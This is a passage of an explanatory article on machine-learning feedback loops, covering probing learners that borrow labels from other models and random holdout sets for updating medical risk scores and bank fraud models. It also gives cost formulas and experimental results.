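| There is a market leader | Which one it is | The leader | The leader has a low full-population risk |
| There is a good subset | Which models are in it | The subset | More than half of the subset are close to the best model |
| Users' preferences are known | Which learner each user prefers | The preferred learner for each $x$ | Each has specialised in its own users |

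Under the last condition, no single model has to be good overall, because the learner assembles general knowledge by using different specialist models for different questions.

For squared loss, their bound on the probing learner's full-population risk has the form

$$O\Big(\tfrac{p+1}{p}\,\epsilon + B + \lambda\lVert\theta^*\rVert^2 + \tfrac{(p+1)\,C}{p\,\lambda\sqrt{n}}\Big)$$

Here $\epsilon$ is the risk of the best model $\theta^*$, $B$ bounds the average squared error of the borrowed labels, $\lambda$ is the strength of a penalty on large parameters, $n$ is the number of queries, and $C$ combines the remaining constants. More queries reduce the last term but not $B$, so the method can't correct for consistently bad labels.

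In the experiments, one learner probed under the fourth condition while the others trained as usual. On the American census data, with five learners, the probing learner's accuracy rose from about 60% to 78%, within about one percentage point of a model trained on everyone. On MovieLens, a dataset of film ratings, the probing learner's mean squared error fell from about 6.2 to 3.5. Probing also helped in a test with nine learners classifying the sentiment of Amazon reviews, where each learner was preferred for one product category. The gains persisted when a moderate fraction of queries went to a random model instead of the preferred one.

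Probing needed little data. On the census task, which had a population of 38,221 people, accuracy was about 68% with five queries, 78% with 50 and 79% with 100. However, the researchers had assigned the users' preferences themselves, so they knew exactly which model to use, whereas a real learner would have to work this out.

Improving a learner's model on the full population can make it worse for the learner's own users. Suppose learner 1 in the earlier overspecialisation example, whose own users are 1% of the population, receives perfect labels and probes with $p = 1$ and no penalty. Its slope falls from 9 to about −0.8, and its full-population risk falls from 99 to 1. But its loss on its own users rises from 0 to 96, because one straight line can't fit both groups. A more flexible model, or one with a feature that separates the groups, could avoid this trade-off.

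Probing gives the learner features from the full population and predictions from other models. Narang and colleagues argue that features are often public or easy to generate, as with film metadata or text prompts. The features of a forged invoice at a bank are neither, so withheld invoices would be missing from the queries as well as the training data. Banks might agree to provide features without outcomes, or to let the learner query their private models. But if every available model had learned from pools without forged invoices, none could label them reliably. The tests also collected all labels once, at the start. Narang and colleagues leave open what happens when learners keep training on one another's changing predictions.

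### A sample that doesn't depend on the model

The most direct remedy is to collect some data that the model can't influence. *Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating* (Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues, 2022) develops this idea for medical risk scores. Its example is a score for pre-eclampsia, a dangerous condition in pregnancy that involves high blood pressure. Doctors can give aspirin to women with high scores, which makes the condition less likely. A model refitted to the outcomes would then underestimate the risk for those women. To prevent this, doctors calculate no score for a random subset of patients, the holdout set, and treat them according to ordinary best practice. The next model trains only on their data.

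The patients in the holdout set bear a cost, because they go without a useful score. If $n$ of $N$ patients are in it, the total cost is

$$c_0\,n + c(n)\,(N-n)$$

where $c_0$ is the average cost per patient without a score, and $c(n)$ is the cost with a score trained on $n$ patients. Suppose $c(n)$ approaches its lowest value, $c_\infty$, like $c_\infty + h/n$. The best size is then $\sqrt{hN/(c_0 - c_\infty)}$, so a population four times as large needs a holdout set only twice as large.

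Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues also consider updating the model more often as the population grows. Under their assumptions about how risks drift and how errors fall with more data, the total cost of the holdout approach grows like $N^{2/3}$, where $N$ is the population size. With ordinary refitting, or no updates at all, it grows at least in proportion to $N$. If the population were 1,000 times as large, the total cost would be about 100 times as large with the holdout approach and at least 1,000 times as large with the alternatives.

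The same idea should burden the banks less when the problem is selective sharing, since no bank has to go without the model. Each bank gives up only the choice of whether to share a small random part of its data, as it would for the audit sample described earlier, except that the learner also trains on these cases. In the settled two-type loop, ten such cases would be enough to estimate B's share about as accurately as the whole pool does.

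The result depends on how the learner uses the random sample. If it mixed the random cases into the pool, so that they made up 10% of the training data, the loop would settle at 0.18 instead of 0.155. If it estimated B's share from the random cases alone, the estimate would be 0.30 on average. A small sample may not be enough to train a model with many parameters, but the learner can compare the sample with the pool to estimate relative sharing rates, then use those rates for inverse-probability weighting of the pool. It can update the rates each time the model changes. This method still assumes that selection depends only on characteristics that the learner compares.

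In Kozodoi and colleagues' tests on randomly approved loans, correcting the training data for selection brought only modest gains, and trying too hard to remove the bias made predictions less accurate. Correcting the evaluation helped more, and could raise profits by about 8% when the lender used the corrected figures to decide how many applicants to accept. A learner with only a small random sample might therefore do best to use it first to test models, and only then to reweight the training data.

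The sample has to be random by design. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues warn against using patients who received a score but no treatment as a holdout set, because the score may have influenced the decision not to treat them. Banks that always share everything may not be a representative sample either, even though their data don't respond to the model. They may have few embarrassing cases and little to lose from sharing, and their fraud may differ from that of other banks.
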